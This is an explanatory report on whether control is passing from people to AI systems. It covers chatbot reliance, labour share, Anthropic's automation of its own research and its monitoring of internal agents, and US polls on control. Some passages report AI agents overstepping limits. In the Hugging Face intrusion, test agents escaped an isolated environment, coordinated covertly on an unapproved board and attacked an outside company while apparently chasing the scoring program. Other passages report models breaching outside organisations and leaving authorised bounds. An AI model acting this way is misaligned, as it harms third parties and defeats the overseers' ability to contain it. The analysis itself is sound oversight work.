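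The study also treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person who came to depend on Claude over a year. It covers only one company's consumer product. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the rating model so that other companies could repeat the analysis.

Under the study's definition, losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment if the person still sees the world accurately and acts on their own values, so someone who can no longer navigate without a satnav is not disempowered. That is reasonable for a study of individual conversations, but it leaves out one part of the handover argument, which is whether people could manage if the service stopped.

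Anthropic (2026) has since let three outside research groups design their own studies of its data. The groups could publish results that embarrassed the company, though it kept the right to review them for privacy, confidential information and accuracy. A Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations in its sample involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced, so most of this is delegation in the strict sense. The group also found that people varied in how well they understood Claude's output, and someone who doesn't understand an answer can't easily tell when to reject it.

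### Companies and wages

Businesses hand over whole tasks to AI more often than individuals do. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77 percent of business uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, meaning the user left the task to the model instead of working on it with the model. The figure for the ordinary chatbot was about 50 percent. The interface is built for programs to call the model, so it attracts tasks of this kind, and the difference is weak evidence of how much of a typical company's work runs this way.

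Most American firms still report that they don't use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) draws on a Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. That is fast growth, but "using AI" can mean that a clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or that a program sets every price. The survey shows that delegation is spreading, but not how many firms could easily stop using AI.

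The gradual disempowerment hypothesis implies that if AI replaces human work, labour's share of income should fall, because more of the money goes to whoever owns the machines. This can happen even while wages rise. If an economy grows from 100 to 200 and total wages from 60 to 80, workers earn a third more, but their share drops from 60 to 40 percent.

Labour's share of income in the American business sector was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century and had fallen to the mid-50s by 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The fall fits the prediction, but much of it came in the 2000s, before AI could do much office work. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. They could attribute a further fall to AI only if it was larger in the industries that had adopted AI most, after allowing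 for these other causes.

Even a clear fall in the labour share would shift bargaining power from workers to owners, not to machines. Profits go to shareholders, who are people or institutions that act for people. For the theory to hold, the owners would also have to lose control.

### How much of its own research Anthropic delegates

Owners would be most likely to lose control where AI develops the next AI, because people might then understand less and less of what they were running. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of this work Claude does, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

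Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" is slightly misleading, since a person still chooses the task. At AL4, Claude has mainly gained the first level of control, over how to carry out the task.

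Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Two companies with the same working habits could get different scores if one wrote more down. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. For nearly all of this work, then, only software checks the agents directly, while people supervise the monitoring. The low rate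 of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, and the published figures aren't enough to determine which.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

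Anthropic then gave METR access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. METR reported in November 2026 that scores for the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

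Those estimates may be too high, but they are consistent with the smaller overall gain. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast, because the slow half would limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review was already among the steps limiting the pace at Anthropic. The more work AI speeds up, the more a company gains by shortening the human review that remains, so competition could weaken human control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

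Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Globaia notes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work but has accepted free use of the companies' models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

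### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment, and nobody at OpenAI had authorised the break-in.

METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Like Tapson's imaginary trader, the agents had an incomplete goal. OpenAI wanted a high score to be evidence of skill at the permitted task, but the agents pursued the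 score by other means.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not know that there was anything to stop. Wiener's patient with ataxia is in a similar position, because he can move his legs but cannot feel where they are.

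This case is the closest in this section to a loss of control to machines. The agents chose a target outside their task, coordinated with each other and affected a company that had never agreed to take part. But the intrusion lasted only three days, people worked out what had happened, and the agents did not prevent OpenAI from containing them.

### Machines or the firms that run them

People often describe all these cases as control passing to machines. It makes more sense to ask in each case who lost control and who, if anyone, gained it:

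| Case | Who lost control | Who gained it | How long until someone restored it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash of 2010 | Investors and traders | Nobody | Minutes |
| Robodebt | People who had received benefits | The government | More than four years |
| Severe reliance on a chatbot | Some users | Partly the company that trains it | Unknown |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents, briefly | About a week after the attack ended |

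The longest loss of control involved the simplest program, and a human institution gained from it. A government or company that benefits from delegating to software has little reason to stop, whereas OpenAI had strong reasons to stop an attack that exposed it to lawsuits and investigation. This suggests that people may find it harder to recover control from an organisation that uses a machine than from a machine that misbehaves, at least while machines are easy to switch off.

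The chatbot case is the least clear. Anthropic decides how Claude responds when a user asks whether to leave a partner, and by changing the model it can change the advice millions of people receive. No individual adviser has had that kind of influence. But Sharma and colleagues found no sign that the company was steering users towards particular decisions. Claude mostly gave people the confirmation they had asked for, and in those cases users lost some control, with little benefit to Anthropic.

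### Taking control back

AI companies interrupted their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The pause covered training meant for products and lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot without permission. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

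These decisions count against the claim that competition already makes it impossible to stop. OpenAI accepted the expense of delaying a product while its rivals were releasing theirs. But the company running the models made each decision, mostly after something had gone wrong, and also decided when to resume. METR's review of mid-August to late October still found Anthropic's progress running at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic has argued that if one company pauses alone, it merely changes who is in front. It wants laboratories in several countries to be able to slow down together and check that the others have done so.

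Governments have gained some power to act when a company won't. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on. It can demand documents, test a model, and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the maker to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

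It would be harder for the European Commission to order the withdrawal of an AI model than it was for California to suspend a few hundred driverless taxis, because by then thousands of European businesses might have built the model into their work. The Commission would also need to learn of a problem in time, and AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence. METR could see Anthropic's data only because Anthropic invited it, and it had to leave out what Anthropic redacted. Unlike METR, the Commission can require a company to hand over its evidence.

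## What the public and experts say about control

Company data and official inquiries show how much people delegate to machines, but rarely whether those people agreed to it or think they could reverse it. Surveys can find this out, but most surveys about AI ask whether people like or fear it, and only a few ask about control.

### The 2035 question

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina invited more than 10,000 technologists, academics, officials and other interested people to look ahead to 2035. They asked whether AI makers would by then design their systems to let people "easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions that affect them. Of the 540 people who replied, 56 percent answered no and 44 percent yes (Anderson and Rainie, 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*).

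The split is a poor forecast because Pew and Elon did not draw a random sample, only about one invitee in twenty replied, and invitees could pass the link on to others. Anderson and Rainie warn that the result describes only the people who answered. They also write, in their account of the method, that the 44 percent "hope or expect" people to be in control, so some of the optimists may have been stating a hope rather than a prediction.

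Many pessimists argued that the companies and governments behind automated systems have little incentive to give users control. Many optimists expected businesses to provide it because customers would demand it. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, argued that people won't use a system that doesn't improve their lives, and its maker won't be able to sell it. His argument holds for a satnav, whose buyer is also its user, but not for a loan-scoring program, because the bank buys the program and the applicant has to live with the result.

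Other pessimists blamed users, who value convenience and rarely use the control they already have. Paul Jones, an information scientist, noted that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. Some thought the systems were too complex for ordinary users to direct.

One of the optimists' main themes was co-evolution. They said that people and technology have always developed together, to most people's benefit, and that regulation, social norms and better education would correct new problems. One anonymous author used "coevolution" less cheerfully to describe their own university, which was "no longer at the top of the knowledge food chain" because Google ran its mail, calendars and shared documents. The author wrote that the results were useful, but the example also describes an institution losing control to a supplier.

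Several respondents thought the question left out who would be in control. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected society to ask "which humans are in control", and whether anyone would hold them accountable. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, could reasonably have answered either yes or no, because he predicted that people would tailor their personal AI to their own values but leave public policy to machines.

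Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, observed in his published reply (*The Future of Human Agency*, 2023) that the question was also ambiguous. It might mean that controllable technology could exist, that it will exist, or that most technology will be controllable. He expected someone to build controllable technology but doubted that people would use it.

### Whether people feel in control

Pew has asked representative samples of American adults how much control they think they have over "whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life", and whether they are comfortable with their control over *how* it is used or would like more. Pew Research Center (2025) gives the results for 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, repeated the questions with 5,023 adults the next year.

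| | Public, August 2024 | Public, June 2025 | AI experts, August to October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have a great deal or quite a bit of control | 14% | 13% | 23% |
| Have some control | 27% | 30% | 31% |
| Have not too much or none | 59% | 57% | 46% |
| Would like more | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Are comfortable with what they have | 19% | 17% | 38% |
| Not sure | 26% | 21% | 4% |

With samples of this size, chance could easily explain the two-point change in the share of people who felt they had little or no control, but it is unlikely to explain the six-point rise in the share who wanted more. A fall in the share who were unsure matches most of that rise. So people did not feel less in control than in the earlier poll, but more of them had decided they wanted more control. Two polls ten months apart are too few to establish a trend.

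The experts felt more in control than the public did and were twice as likely to be comfortable with the control they had, yet they were about as likely to want more. Knowing how AI works evidently doesn't remove the wish for more control, perhaps because experts can't change how a bank or an employer uses it either. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 61 percent of experts at universities wanted more control, compared with 50 percent of those in private companies. Pew did not weight the expert sample, so these figures describe only the experts who took part.

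One weakness of Pew's question about wanting more control is that it mentions no trade-offs. Fewer people might have said yes if Pew had asked whether they would pay more, wait longer or spend an evening changing settings to get that control. The available answers matter too. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, including 37 percent in a recent Pew poll. Pew's question about control offers "not sure" but no answer for people who want more control over some uses of AI and less bother with others.

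### Which humans, and control of what

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 62 percent of Americans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk of this kind of dependence, which the handover argument describes. Only 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction.

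That same month, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Such a large majority is possible partly because the phrase doesn't specify which humans. An employer and an employee could both want human control, each meaning control by themselves. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay by a pollster, reports that 86 percent of business leaders thought firms should prioritize owning and controlling the AI they use. In the pollster's focus groups, young people worried that AI was moving control from workers to employers.

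CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a September poll of 2,051 adults, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most wanted companies and government to manage AI together, and very few wanted to stop it altogether.

People also tend to view AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on others. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults, 1,163 of whom used chatbots or similar systems. Of all the adults surveyed, 55 percent were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15 percent were confident. But among users, 42 percent said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and 8 percent said AI had made it worse.

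Both answers could be correct, since one is about the future and the other is about the present. Still, people are poor judges of their own skills, as METR's trial with programmers showed, and 39 percent of the users in Rainie and Anderson's poll said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers.

All these polls are American, and views elsewhere may differ. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that concern was lower in many of 24 other countries. But lower concern doesn't show what people there think about control. They might feel in control of AI, trust the government to control it, or have given it little thought.

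### Feeling in control and having control

A poll can measure how much control people think they have, but they may have less or more than they think. A job applicant who doesn't know that a program rejected her can't complain about the program. A man who dislikes the AI answers in his search results may say he has no control over them, although he could switch to another search engine.

People may also overlook much of the AI they encounter. In 2024, 79 percent of the experts Pew surveyed thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 27 percent of Americans said they did. The experts may have overestimated, or they may have counted systems that most people don't recognise as AI. If the experts were right, many respondents were considering only the AI they recognised when they judged how much control they had.

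People's confidence is no better as a guide to how much control they have. Shaw and Nave's participants felt surer of their answers when they used a chatbot, even though it was often wrong. A survey would have found them satisfied with decisions that someone else's hidden instructions to the chatbot had partly determined. To measure control, researchers have to test whether people can refuse or correct a machine's decision, or manage without the machine.

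### Driving, hiring and medicine

People's views of AI depend heavily on which decision it would make. In 2024 Pew asked whether AI would do various jobs better or worse than the people who do them now. Some respondents expected no difference or weren't sure.

| Task | Public: AI better | Public: AI worse | Experts: AI better | Experts: AI worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving someone somewhere | 19% | 37% | 51% | 26% |
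| Making a medical diagnosis | 26% | 33% | 41% | 31% |
| Deciding who gets a loan | 19% | 39% | 41% | 31% |
| Making a hiring decision | 11% | 51% | 19% | 55% |
| Deciding who gets parole | 10% | 49% | 20% | 48% |

The public and the experts disagreed most about driving, where crash records allow some comparison between machines and people. They largely agreed that AI would do worse than people at hiring and parole decisions, where performance is harder to measure.

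These answers show how well people think machines would perform, not whether they would consent to using them. Someone can believe that a machine drives better and still want to drive, or think it drives worse and accept a cheap ride. Pew came closer to measuring consent when it asked whether people would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. Among the public, 13 percent said yes and 63 percent said no, while 51 percent of the experts said yes. Pew's list of tasks did not include weapons. A poll about autonomous weapons would also be limited because voters can consent to their own army using them, but not on behalf of the people attacked.

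The clearest evidence on what people would delegate to AI comes from medicine. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI should do each of eight tasks alone, do it with a final human review, or not be used. For translating a patient's conversations, 26 percent accepted AI alone, 52 percent wanted human review and 12 percent wanted no AI. For deciding insurance claims, 5 percent accepted AI alone and 46 percent wanted no AI.

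Respondents were less willing to delegate as the stakes rose, and even for translation the most popular choice kept a human in the loop. But the poll didn't cover how thorough the human's review should be, so a person who approves each claim in a few seconds would technically count.

People can also consent to more than they realise. Kennedy and colleagues found that 70 percent of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. That description would fit both a careful system that refers suspicious cases to an investigator and a system like Robodebt.

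### What people say and what they do

Americans complain about their lack of control over AI while increasingly using it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. This growth can be taken as evidence that people are giving away the control they want only if they want that control over their own use of chatbots.

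People's use of AI for everyday tasks roughly matches what they find acceptable. In 2025, 73 percent of adults were willing to let AI assist them at least a little, well above the share who used chatbots some months later. Chatbots are only one kind of assistance, but these figures give no sign that people were delegating more than they wanted to. Search is different because search engines often show an AI summary above the results even when users haven't requested one. Six in ten adults read these summaries, more than use chatbots, but reading one is weak evidence of wanting it.

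The apparent contradiction is larger in medicine. Yam and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable. Yet 20 percent of adults ask chatbots for medical advice, and 49 percent of the AI users in Rainie and Anderson's poll said AI had played a part in managing a medical condition. The 20 percent could all belong to the 30 percent who are comfortable. Even someone who asks chatbots for medical advice but is uncomfortable with AI in their healthcare isn't necessarily inconsistent, because they choose when to ask about a rash and can ignore the answer, but may not know when a doctor's diagnosis came from a program.

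Few Americans expect ever to trust AI to *make* important decisions, yet 43 percent of users told Rainie and Anderson that they used it *for* major decisions. Someone who asks AI for advice on a mortgage and then chooses one has still made the decision. Whether that choice is more than a formality depends on how often people check the advice. In the same poll, 73 percent of users said they followed AI's recommendations at least sometimes, and 66 percent said they checked its accuracy against other sources, but the results don't show whether they checked the recommendations they followed. The answers are also self-reported, and someone who checked one recommendation last month may sincerely say they check.

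The record is firmer for driving, since Waymo counts its rides. Its passenger numbers are growing, though 37 percent of Americans thought in 2024 that AI would drive worse than a person. Both can be true because the passengers live in a few cities and chose to ride. Cyclists and pedestrians on the same streets didn't choose to share them with the cars, and have to persuade a regulator if they object.
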